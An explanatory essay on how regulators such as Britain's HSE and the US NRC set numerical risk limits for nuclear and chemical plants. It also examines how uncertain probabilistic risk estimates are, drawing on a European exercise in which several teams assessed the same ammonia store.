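# Risk limits under uncertainty: setting them and judging uncertain risk estimates against them

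## Risk limits, risk estimates and the kinds of uncertainty

A risk limit is a level of risk above which a regulator or a company judges an activity unacceptable. Regulators of nuclear power, chemical works, offshore platforms and spaceflight all use such limits in much the same way. Someone sets the limit in advance, analysts estimate an activity's risk, and a decision-maker compares the two. Suppose a nuclear power station must keep its yearly chance of a fatal accident below 1 in 10,000, and its operator's analysts estimate the chance at 3 in 100,000. The estimate is less than a third of the limit, so the station appears to pass.

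How far that result can be relied on depends on what the people involved know. The regulator chose the limit and so knows it exactly. The operator's assessor knows how the figure of 3 in 100,000 was reached, including which failure rates come from records, which come from an engineer's judgement, and what the analysis leaves out. The regulator can ask to see all of this, but neither the regulator nor the assessor knows the actual risk.

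### The limit, the estimate and the true risk

Much of the British vocabulary on the subject comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's industrial safety regulator. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) treats risk as the chance of harm and its consequences taken together. Anyone who states a risk therefore has to specify an event, its severity and its probability over some period, so a figure such as "one in 10,000" is incomplete on its own. A hazard is a thing's potential to do harm, whatever the chance that it will. A tank of chlorine is a hazard, and the risk depends on how the owner stores the chlorine and who lives nearby.

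The risk limit is a decision. People can argue that it is too strict or too lax, but no measurement could show it to be false. The assessed risk is an estimate, so it can be wrong. It usually comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident sequences and estimates how often each occurs and what harm it does. HSE gives a simplified example. The main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, a rate that analysts take from similar systems elsewhere. The reactor should then shut down, but the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 10 million that the pumps fail and the reactor does not shut down. A full assessment adds up the results for many thousands of such sequences.

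HSE warned readers not to take the estimated overall chance of failure literally. When analysts put it at 1 in a million a year, they mean that it is about a hundred times smaller than the chances people can judge from experience, such as the yearly chance of dying in a motor accident, which was then around 1 in 10,000.

Nobody can observe the true risk when accidents are this rare. If the station's real yearly chance of a fatal accident were exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, it would have a 99.6% chance of running for forty years without one. If the real chance were 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, the chance of forty accident-free years would still be 96%. The regulator therefore learns almost nothing from such a record about whether the station's risk is above or below the limit. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 30,000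 accident-free years at this station or others just like it.

Some social scientists doubt that a hazard has a true risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE's general account of how it makes decisions, describes a theory that minds and cultures shape the concept of risk, so people may never agree on one physical quantity as the "true" risk from a hazard. The theory is strongest where people disagree about what to count as harm. Once they have agreed to count deaths from accidents at one station, "true risk" can have a fairly definite meaning: the rate at which such accidents would occur over a very long run of identical stations. That rate is an idealisation, but without something like it, an estimate could not be wrong.

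### Individual and societal risk

The example so far does not specify whose death the limit refers to. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm in a year. The analyst chooses that person by where they live or what they do, and the choice matters a great deal. HSE points out that quoting the national average risk of dying in a hang-glider would be meaningless, because most people never fly one. For a nuclear station, the relevant person is a hypothetical neighbour in the most exposed position. HSE's own limit for any member of the public, from any large industrial plant, is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the station's limit is easiest to understand as a limit of this kind.

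A limit on individual risk does not restrict how many people an accident may kill at once. HSE, which also advises planners on building near chemical sites, describes a supermarket on land where a permanent resident would run a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Each shopper spends little time there and so runs a far smaller risk, but the shop is full of people and a major accident would be a disaster. Societal risk is the risk to the population as a whole, and analysts commonly express it as the chance of an accident that kills a stated number of people.

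Regulators can limit societal risk with an FN-line. N stands for a number of deaths and F for the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. For every N, the line gives the highest F that the regulator will tolerate. One British line came from a committee that studied the transport of dangerous substances. The committee started from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames whose risks HSE had examined closely, and fixed one point on the line at 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. It then drew the line through that point with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, which means that F multiplied by N stays constant at 500 × 1/5,000 = 0.1:

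F(N) ≤ 0.1 / N

Accidents that kill 10 or more people may then happen at most once in 100 years, those that kill 100 or more once in 1,000 years, and those that kill 1,000 or more once in 10,000 years. A slope of −1 adds no penalty for very large accidents, whereas with a slope of −2, an accident with ten times the deaths would have to be a hundred times rarer.

An activity has to stay under the line at every value of N, and the frequency at each N includes all accidents with N or more deaths. Suppose a port has, on average, one accident that kills 100 people every 2,000 years and one that kills 1,000 people every 5,000 years. Accidents with 100 or more deaths then have a combined frequency of 7 in 10,000 a year, which is under the line. Accidents with 1,000 or more deaths have a frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year, twice what the line allows, so the port fails.

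### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

So far the limit has been a single line between pass and fail, but British practice uses two boundaries, which create three bands. Above the upper boundary, HSE regards a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the operator must reduce it or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. Below the lower boundary, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually press for further reduction. Risks between the two are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For an individual's risk of death, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, and the lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both.

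HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one, which people take more or less as it stands. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and keep looking for ways to reduce it. A risk can be tolerable to society as a whole even if some of the people who bear it would never have agreed to it.

ALARP has its legal root in *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, which HSE treats as the key authority. The Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road, and held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. An operator must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and HSE expects proportionately more spending the closer a risk is to the upper boundary. The scheme thus combines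 ideas of fairness and efficiency that might otherwise conflict. The upper boundary protects each individual regardless of cost, and below it costs and benefits largely determine what is done.

At a risk of 3 in 100,000, the station falls in the tolerable band. Its operator has met the limit but must still show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable. If the station were new, it would exceed a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, which HSE adopted for new nuclear stations after a public inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

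HSE describes its boundaries as guidelines and warns against applying them rigidly. Even so, industry uses the 2001 document widely, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

### Where the doubt comes from

Suppose the station's assessed risk is wrong by a factor of ten. If it is ten times too high, the true risk is 3 in a million and the station is still in the tolerable band. If it is ten times too low, the true risk is 3 in 10,000, and the regulator has approved a station it would have judged unacceptable. To judge whether an error that large is plausible, we need to know what kind of uncertainty the estimate has.

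*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the standard classification of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from the randomness of events. A pump that fails on average once in 100 years may fail tomorrow, and no amount of study will reveal the date. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. An example is uncertainty about whether the pump fails on average once in 100 years or once in 40.

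The figure of 3 in 100,000 already expresses aleatory uncertainty, since the purpose of a PRA is to describe random failures. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether that figure is right. The two are easy to confuse because both are stated as probabilities. A fatal accident next year would not by itself prove the estimate wrong, but it would give the regulator good reason to re-examine it.

Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty according to the part of the analysis it affects. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the input values. Suppose the pump failure rate of once in 100 years is based on 3 failures in 300 years of combined operation at similar stations. A standard 90% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about once in 370 years to about once in 39 years. Because analysts multiply this rate by the other numbers in the sequence, an error in it changes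 the result by the same factor. It is also not always clear from a maintenance log whether a fault would have stopped the pump from doing its job in an accident.

Model uncertainty arises when analysts can represent the plant in several ways and none is clearly the right one. The station has two emergency feedwater pumps, so that one can fail without harm. If each fails once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. If instead 5% of failures have a common cause that disables both pumps, such as a loss of electrical supply, both will fail together about once in 1,700 demands. The two models of the same pumps therefore give results that differ by a factor of about six.

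Analysts usually deal with model uncertainty by picking one model and testing how much the result changes under others. Where the profession has settled on a "consensus model", one with a published basis, peer review and wide adoption, the NRC guidance essentially lets analysts treat the choice of model as settled. This makes assessments easier to compare but does not show that pumps behave as the model assumes. Drouin and colleagues also concede that the line between parameter and model uncertainty is blurred, and the 5% in the pump example could be classed as either.

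Completeness uncertainty comes from what the analysis leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate and known. The station's PRA may not cover earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down for maintenance, and analysts have no agreed method for including the effects of ageing or of a badly run organisation. They can often calculate a pessimistic upper bound on the risk from a known omission and show that it is small. They cannot do this for a failure that nobody has thought of, so the guidance relies on other protections, including safety margins. HSE uses the word "ignorance" for a lack of awareness of factors that matter. Its remedy is to involve people from many disciplines and to show outsiders the reasoning early.

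In 1988 the British regulator, HSE, judged the chance that plant failure would cause an uncontrolled release of radioactivity from a modern reactor to be of the order of 1 in a million a year. To allow for factors that the analysis could not then quantify, it gave the final figure as somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The same allowance, a factor of up to ten, would put the risk for the station in the example between 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000, a range that includes the limit of 1 in 10,000.

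## How the number for a limit is chosen

The station in the example has to keep its neighbours' yearly risk of death below 1 in 10,000. Whoever chooses that figure has to justify it. Regulators have based limits on the risks people already accept, the risk of death from other causes, an industry's past record, the cost of saving a life and the consent of those exposed. Most real limits are based on more than one of these.

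### Risks people already accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out acceptable levels of risk from national accident statistics. His method, known as revealed preference, treats the risks a society has lived with as evidence of the risks it is willing to run. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out the two assumptions the method needs. Accident records must show a consistent pattern in how many deaths people put up with, and the preferences behind that pattern must last long enough to guide future decisions.

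Starr drew three tentative conclusions. People accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk when they choose it as when others impose it. They seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The risk they accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that his relationships between risk and benefit depended heavily on how he had handled the data. His third-power rule came partly from miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages. But miners would earn something even in a safe job. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the work itself, the risk was proportional to the remaining pay. For other voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had placed one of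 them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. Fitting the other three gave a sixth power. The voluntary and involuntary curves then crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

The benefits were as uncertain as the curves. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, based on the national income that would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a value based on the industry's output would be about $100. If acceptable risk rose with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference alone would change the acceptable risk from power stations by a factor of 1,000.

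The main difficulty with the method would remain even with better data. Statistics record the risks that people ran, which may differ from the risks they thought they were running, and don't record what else they could have done. Starr had noticed that more people travelled by car as driving became safer. Otway and Cohen pointed out that incomes had roughly quadrupled over the same period, so more people may have travelled by car because they could afford one.

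HSE used a more modest version of the argument, without curves, for its worker limit. It set the limit at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 because that was around the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced higher risks. HSE then reasoned that the limit for a member of the public, from any single large plant, had to be at least ten times lower, so it chose 1 in 10,000. HSE noted that this was also about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, but did not give that as the reason for the number.

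The limit for people who live beside a nuclear station therefore comes from the death rates of miners, roofworkers and offshore oil workers. Some of these workers may have taken their jobs because nothing else paid as well. If British construction and mining had been safer, the same reasoning would have produced a stricter limit for the station's neighbours, even though the station and its neighbours would have been the same.

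Vatn's *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem* reports a similar argument from offshore safety, for limiting anyone's yearly chance of being killed to 1 in 1,000. The argument is that most people already run a risk of about that size, so it cannot be totally unacceptable. But a job at that limit would add its risk to the one a person already runs. By HSE's figures, a British man of 20 at the time had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year from any cause, and such a job would more than double it.

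### Comparison with other causes of death

A regulator can avoid that problem by allowing only a small addition to the risk of death people already face. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* applies this test to a limit of 1 in a million a year for people living near hazardous plants. The Danes least likely to die are girls aged 6 to 12, whose yearly risk from all causes is slightly under 1 in 10,000. An added risk of 1 in a million raises their risk by about 1%, and raises older people's by a smaller percentage. The agency considers the 1% increase sufficiently low.

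Using the group with the lowest mortality makes the limit much stricter. HSE put a 60-year-old man's chance of dying within the year at 1 in 65. One per cent of that is 1 in 6,500, which is well above the British limit for the public. The Danish agency justifies its choice by the principle that everyone is entitled to the same protection, so a limit low enough for a ten-year-old applies to everybody. This supports using the lowest rate, but it does not explain why 1% of that rate is small enough.

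HSE's lower boundary of 1 in a million has a similar basis. HSE described it as a very small addition to the ordinary risks of life, about equal to the chance of being electrocuted at home and a hundredth of the chance of dying on the roads. People do not change their behaviour because of risks of that size, as long as they get some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, still treats tolerability of risk as central to its framework.

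In the United States, two inquiries into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor urged the NRC to explain more clearly what level of safety it was aiming for. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards produced the first trial limits in 1980. The committee set the limit on risk to a reactor's closest neighbours well below the sum of their other risks, and below the risk from the main competing source of electricity. For society as a whole, it compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large reactor. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output,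 equal to the lowest estimate for coal, with a goal of fewer than two.

The NRC's 1986 safety goals use percentages instead. An average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents of no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 4 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is 4 in 10 million a year. The nearby population's cancer risk from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of its cancer risk from all other causes. *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making* (Berg, 2008) explains that goals of this kind rest on the idea that a plant should not significantly increase anyone's risk of death, and that the percentage defines "significantly" in a way an analyst can check.

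The choice of 0.1% still needs justifying, since the Danish agency was satisfied with 1%. A percentage also ties the goal to things unrelated to reactors. The permitted risk from nuclear accidents would fall if a country's roads became safer, and it would be higher in countries with more dangerous roads.

### An industry's record and the cost of saving a life

Some limits are based on an industry's own accident records. In *Defining risk acceptance criteria in occupational settings*, Rodrigues, Arezes and Leão did this for Portuguese furniture makers, who employed 31,134 people in 2010 and recorded 4,578 accidents. They fitted a curve to the number of working days lost in each accident and took it as the most severe pattern of injury a company should tolerate. To find a lower, acceptable level, they sent 1,775 safety practitioners a questionnaire asking them to judge 79 accident scenarios,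 and 147 completed it. They also suggested stricter limits for companies with a stronger safety culture.

The approach assumes that what an industry achieves now is at least tolerable. That makes the limit realistic, but an industry with a terrible record would get a lenient one. The approach would also fail for rare disasters. Only two of the furniture accidents were fatal, and with so few deaths in a year, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 deaths a year, a thirtyfold range. A nuclear station may never have had a fatal accident, in which case there would be no record to start from.

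Economists start from the cost of reducing risk. If safety measures become more expensive as the remaining risk shrinks, money spent on the last small reduction might save more lives elsewhere. The NRC's advisory committee accepted this in part. Once a reactor had met the other limits, its operator would have to pay for any improvement that cost up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death it prevented, or $5 million for each early death. A $10 million improvement expected to prevent half a delayed cancer death would cost $20 million per death, so the operator could leave it out.

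The committee chose its dollar figures by judgement. The Life Quality Index, which Nathwani, Lind and Pandey proposed in 1997, derives a spending limit from national statistics. It combines income per person (g), life expectancy at birth (e) and the fraction of life that people spend working (w):

L = g^w × e^(1 − w)

A safety measure reduces income and increases life expectancy, and it is worth having if L does not fall. For small changes, this means the percentage gain in life expectancy must be at least w/(1 − w) times the percentage loss of income, where w is the fraction of life spent working. If people spend one-eighth of their lives working, that ratio is one-seventh. A measure that costs everyone 1% of their income must add at least one-seventh of 1% to life expectancy, or about 42 days in a country where life expectancy is 80 years.

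The index uses working time to measure how people weigh income against the rest of life, which makes it less objective than it looks beside a committee's judgement. This is another use of revealed preference, and it has the same weakness if people cannot choose their hours. The index also justifies spending more per life in rich countries than in poor ones, because 1% of a larger income is more money.

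An operator who follows either kind of spending rule may stop paying for safety while a few people still face a high risk. Suppose ten people live beside a plant and each runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. A £50 million barrier would remove the risk, but over forty years it would prevent only 0.4 deaths on average, at £125 million per death prevented. No ordinary valuation of a life would justify that cost. The ten neighbours would stay at ten times the British limit, and protecting people in their position is the main reason to have a limit as well as a spending rule.

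### Consent and public deliberation

Perhaps the neighbours should decide how much risk is tolerable, since they bear it. HSE accepted something close to this when it wrote that such judgements were for the people who have to bear the risks as well as for experts. It published its limits because Sir Frank Layfield had recommended publishing guidelines in his 1986 report on the public inquiry into a proposed station at Sizewell. He wanted the public, experts and Parliament to be able to respond. HSE published the comments it received on its first version and took them into account when it revised the document.

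By then a second inquiry, into the Hinkley Point nuclear station, had examined the figures. Its inspector, Michael Barnes, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as its general limit and made Barnes's figure the benchmark for new nuclear stations. Public deliberation led to this benchmark, but HSE also considered whether it was practical, noting that a new station could broadly achieve the lower risk and that analysts could measure it.

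Consent has a serious weakness as the sole basis for a limit. *Risk within reason* warns that spending is likely to be extravagant when those who bear a risk do not share the cost of reducing it. Neighbours who pay only a tiny part of a power station's safety costs have every reason to ask for the lowest limit. If each of them could veto the station, one refusal would stop it, however large the benefit to everyone else. HSE therefore relied on public discussion, representative institutions and the courts, which can balance the neighbours' interests against those of people who need the electricity. These procedures give the decision legitimacy, but they do not give participants a reason to prefer one number to another.

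Deliberation may also lead to different limits for risks that carry the same chance of death. HSE noted that people seem to tolerate the idea of being electrocuted at home more readily than the idea of being poisoned. Someone who thinks dread is itself a harm can defend different limits, though anyone who counts only deaths will regard them as inconsistent.

### What the number counts

Even a well-argued number means little until someone specifies what it applies to. In Britain, 1 in a million a year is only the lower boundary. In the Netherlands, Berg reports, the same figure is the highest risk a plant may impose on anyone, calculated for a one-year-old child who stays at the same spot for the next seventy years. The trade publication edie reports that HSE treated a risk of no more than 1 in a million a year as "no danger" when deciding whether a former nuclear site could give up its licence.

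The choice of number depends as much on the event as on the role. In 1973 American regulatory staff proposed that a serious reactor accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and defined "serious" by radiation doses above the limits used to choose reactor sites. In 1976 the advisory committee proposed the same frequency for an accident as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. By then, according to the NRC's history, experts generally agreed that doses above the siting limits would not necessarily have serious consequences. The two proposals used the same number but would have required quite different levels of safety.

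HSE's limit for the public, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, applies to each plant separately. Suppose a company builds five small plants next to each other, and each exposes the nearest neighbour to a yearly risk of 6 in 100,000. Every plant is below the limit, but the neighbour's total risk is 3 in 10,000. The site would exceed the limit if the regulator treated it as a single plant.

Analysts can split accidents in the same way. The Danish agency criticises an older Danish method for judging each accident scenario separately, with no rule for adding up the results. If an analyst divides "the tank leaks" into ten equally likely types of leak, each one is a tenth as likely as the original, and all ten may pass although the tank is as dangerous as before. French practice has a related gap because assessors consider heat, toxic gas and blast separately and do not add up their frequencies.

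The result also depends on whose risk is measured. Barnes suggested that the average risk to a station's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on who counts as a worker. If 100 maintenance staff each face a risk of 1 in 2,000, their average is too high. Including 200 office staff who face no risk lowers the average to 1 in 6,000, which is within the limit, although the maintenance staff are no safer. The American goals similarly protect an average person in the area, whereas HSE's limit protects a hypothetical person in the most exposed position.

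Averaging over time can also hide short periods of high risk. The NRC (1998) noted that its goals use annual averages and that the risk can be much higher for short periods, such as when operators lower the water level in a reactor's cooling system during a shutdown. Suppose that for one week the station in the example runs a risk equivalent to 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times its limit. That week adds about 2 in 100,000 to the yearly total. If the rest of the year adds 1 in 100,000, the total is about 3 in 100,000, which is still within the limit.

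A regulator setting a limit for transport has to choose whether to measure risk per journey or per hour. If every flight has a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash, whatever its length, a one-hour flight has a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour and a ten-hour flight has a risk of 1 in 100 million per hour. A limit of 1 in 20 million per flight hour would prohibit the short flight and allow the long one, although a passenger is equally likely to die on either. A person's yearly risk depends on how often they fly. At 1 in 10 million per flight, a passenger who takes two flights a year has a yearly risk of 2 in 10 million, while a pilot who makes 500 has a yearly risk of 5 in 100,000.

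The regulator has to choose the unit of a risk limit according to what the limit should protect. A limit per person protects someone who lives near several plants, but it leaves the regulator to decide which plant must cut its risk. A limit per unit of electricity allows a fair comparison between coal and nuclear power, but it lets a larger plant cause more deaths. The regulator also has to prevent companies from dividing their activities to get under the limit.

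### Is the line arbitrary?

Suppose two stations have true yearly risks of 0.99 and 1.01 in 10,000. The first is below the British limit and the second is above it. For a neighbour, the difference in risk is 2 in a million, and it is hard to see any moral difference between the stations.

This is a good objection to the view that risk suddenly becomes wrong at the limit, but a weaker one to having a limit. If an increase of 0.02 in 10,000 never matters, a regulator who accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 must also accept 1.02 in 10,000, then 1.04, and after 450 such steps the permitted risk is 1 in 1,000. A regulator who wants to refuse some risks has to stop somewhere, and wherever that is, some refused risks will be only slightly larger than accepted ones.

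The grounds for limits do not justify very precise numbers. HSE set its figure for workers at "around" 1 in 1,000 and divided it by a round ten to get its figure for the public. Limits on large accidents are no more exact. For accidents that kill ten or more people, the frequency Flanders allows is ten times the frequency the Netherlands allows. Both use a slope of −2 on the FN-line, and the Danish agency concedes that no specific argument supports that slope, because nobody can quantify the reasons for extra caution about large accidents. Vatn thinks that companies often define their criteria rather arbitrarily and that the results do not reflect real preferences. These grounds are enough to reject 1 in 100 as far too high for a station's neighbours, but not to show that 1 in 10,000 is better than 1 in 12,000.

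An exact number still has practical advantages. Designers need to know the requirement before they build, and the public needs a standard to hold the regulator to. In *SECY-89-102*, Chilk (1990) told the NRC's staff that when the commission published its safety goals, it hoped that stating what was safe enough would improve public understanding and confidence.

A common limit also helps regulators treat similar cases alike. HSE extended its nuclear framework to other industries largely to make its decisions consistent. But a shared limit does not guarantee equal treatment if assessors calculate risk differently. Dutch authorities therefore prescribe the method of calculation, and since 2008 they have required companies to use a particular software package. According to the Danish agency, the Dutch authorities consider comparable results more important than correct ones. One drawback is that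 the standard failure rates do not account for extra safety measures at a particular site, so a company that installs them gets no credit.

Choosing the limit before a station is built also helps the regulator resist pressure for a lenient one. Suppose a company has spent billions on a station and its assessors then report a risk of 1.3 in 10,000. If the regulator has not yet chosen a limit, the company has a strong incentive to argue for 1.5 in 10,000, and refusing would mean wasting a finished station.

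None of these advantages depends on the exact figure. A limit of 1 in 9,000 would be just as predictable and just as easy to apply equally. The number is therefore partly a convention, which is reasonable once the other arguments have narrowed the range. Choosing it by convention alone would be a mistake, because a limit of 1 in 100 would be equally predictable but would expose the neighbours to a hundred times the risk.

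### Who should set the number

Countries differ on who chooses the number. Berg reviewed nuclear regulation and found that the regulator sets most criteria, while some are fixed in law and others are proposed by an official commission or by the companies that design and run the plants. Most countries treat the numbers as targets and say little about what should happen if a plant exceeds them. Berg names Britain and the Netherlands as exceptions that require compliance, although Britain's HSE describes its boundaries as guidelines.

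Norwegian offshore regulation requires each operator to define its own limits for major accidents and environmental damage. According to Vatn, the operator also decides which events to limit, which might include the death of a worker, an accident that kills five or more people, or the loss of every escape route within an hour. The operator then has to take responsibility for these choices and cannot point to the regulator's figure. Because it knows its own platforms, it can also set limits for dangers that a national rule would miss.

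Abrahamsen and Aven take the opposite view in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012). The economic case for this is that a company pays only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose an explosion would cost the operator £1 billion and society as a whole £5 billion, including deaths, pollution and the operator's own losses. A safety measure that reduces the yearly chance of an explosion by 1 in 1,000 is then worth £1 million a year to the operator and £5 million to society. If the measure costs £3 million a year, the operator is better off without it, at everyone else's expense. An operator that sets its own limit can choose one that does not require the measure.

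Liability law could close the gap by making the operator pay the full £5 billion, but a bankrupt company will not pay it. Reputation also helps, but mostly after an accident. The economic argument therefore seems stronger for limits that protect the public, while the case for company-set limits is stronger for details the regulator cannot see from outside.

An authority can set the outer limit while companies set stricter limits of their own. For example, EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a proposed British reactor design, describes the company's design objectives for workers and the public. These correspond to the regulator's "broadly acceptable" levels, well below the risk level at which the regulator would have to refuse permission.

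## How far risk estimates can be wrong

Whether a facility passes depends on its risk estimate as well as on the limit the regulator compares it with. The nuclear station passed because its analysts estimated its risk at 3 in 100,000 a year rather than 3 in 10,000. European researchers have had several teams estimate the risk of the same chemical plant, then compared the results to see how much they depended on who produced them.

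### One ammonia plant, seven teams

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, coordinated the first exercise between 1988 and 1990. Eleven teams took part. The plant had a sea terminal for refrigerated ammonia, a 15,000-tonne tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage, according to CORDIS, the Commission's research database. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' results differed greatly, but that the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail. The second exercise, also called ASSURANCE, was meant to do that.

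The exercise ran from 1998 to 2001 and again used an ammonia store. The seven teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and HSE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that every team had the same plant documents, joined the same site visit and saw the answers to every other team's questions. They all assessed the same reference accidents, such as the rupture of a tank, but each used its own methods and failure data. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh only counted how many independent failures it would take to cause one.

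The six teams' estimates were closest for the break of a particular 4-inch pipe, where the highest was 12 times the lowest. For half of the accidents, the highest estimate was at least about 150 times the lowest. The teams disagreed most about the arm that connects a road tanker to the plant. One team expected it to break or come loose about once in 270 years, and another expected this once in nearly 7 million years.

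Some of the causes were mundane. The teams had different ideas of how much pipe an accident covered, so one counted 10 metres of the feed pipeline and another counted 1,000. The team with the highest estimate for a 10-inch pipe assumed it was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the team with the lowest assumed 20. Teams also took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database, and did not all consider the same causes of failure.

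The organisers blamed some of this on the exercise itself, since analysts working for a real plant could have asked its staff. So the organisers specified the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The median ratio fell from about 150 to about 44. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences were mostly within one or two orders of magnitude, except for the tanker arm. But in their own figures, the ratio was still about 600 for the arm that unloads ships, and for the rupture of a road tanker it grew from about 150 to 3,000 because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

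The estimates for the tanker arm still differed by a factor of 14,000. The highest came from a team that had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flange badly. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team used its own judgement for the other three, which accounted for most of its estimate. The organisers called this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and noted that without it the range would have been within two orders of magnitude. But a truck can move while connected, even though there is no published rate for this, so the team's analysis may have been the most complete of the six. Discarding it would have brought the estimates closer together but would not necessarily have made them more accurate.

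### From frequencies to decisions

The teams also disagreed about how far a cloud of ammonia would travel. When they modelled the rupture of a ship's tank, their assumptions about how much ammonia would evaporate from the water ranged from 8% to 60%. In calm weather, estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. For the big refrigerated tank, the main problem was that the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some released the whole contents into the air at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one modelled a hole in 40% of the roof.

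Planners use such results to draw contours around a plant. A person who was always inside a contour would face a yearly risk of death above a given level. Five teams produced comparable contours, and the table gives the radius of a circle with the same area as each one.

| Team | Risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | Risk of 1 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m |
| 2 | 125 m | 925 m |
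| 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m |
| 4 | 545 m | 820 m |
| 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m |

The outer contours differ by only a factor of two, far less than the earlier ratios in the thousands. One reason is that risk falls steeply with distance, so a large change in risk moves the contour only a little. At 1,310 metres, team 3 put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while teams 2, 4 and 5 put it below 1 in a million. The choice of team can still change a planning decision. If a planner allows new houses only where the risk is below 1 in a million, and treats the contours as circles, a house 1,000 metres away would be allowed on the figures of teams 2 and 4 but not on those of the other three.

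Wide disagreement between estimates does not always change the conclusion. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the teams' estimates of the number of deaths ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit on societal risk allows 10 deaths at that frequency, so the plant failed on every estimate. The organisers had invented an unusually dense population next to it. The six teams that estimated frequencies also agreed that a road tanker rupture was the least likely of the accidents, though their first estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of 150. An analysis can therefore show fairly well which danger to tackle first, even if it is unreliable for judging whether the total risk is below a limit.

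A team's stated uncertainty may not reflect any of this. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which individual teams gave error ranges much narrower than the differences between the teams' results.

### Scatter and bias

Nobody knows the true risk of the ammonia plant, so the exercise could not show which team was right, but the spread between the estimates does set a minimum for the error. If one estimate is 100 times another, at least one is wrong by a factor of ten or more, because even a true value ten times the lower estimate would be only a tenth of the higher one. By the same reasoning, at least one estimate for the tanker arm was wrong by a factor of more than 100, even after the teams had adopted common assumptions.

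Risk estimates could be wrong by much more than they differ from each other. A regulator can reduce the effect of those differences by averaging estimates from more teams, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the estimates share. If every team leaves out the same kind of accident, the average will be too low however many teams there are, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than it is.

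Detecting bias requires something to compare the estimates with, and for gas clouds there are field measurements. HSE (2022) presented a comparison in which one group of models gave concentrations spread over one to two orders of magnitude. In some tests, most of the models also tended to predict concentrations below the measured ones far from the release. Averaging those models would have reduced the scatter, but the average would still have been too low at the distances where neighbours are likely to live.

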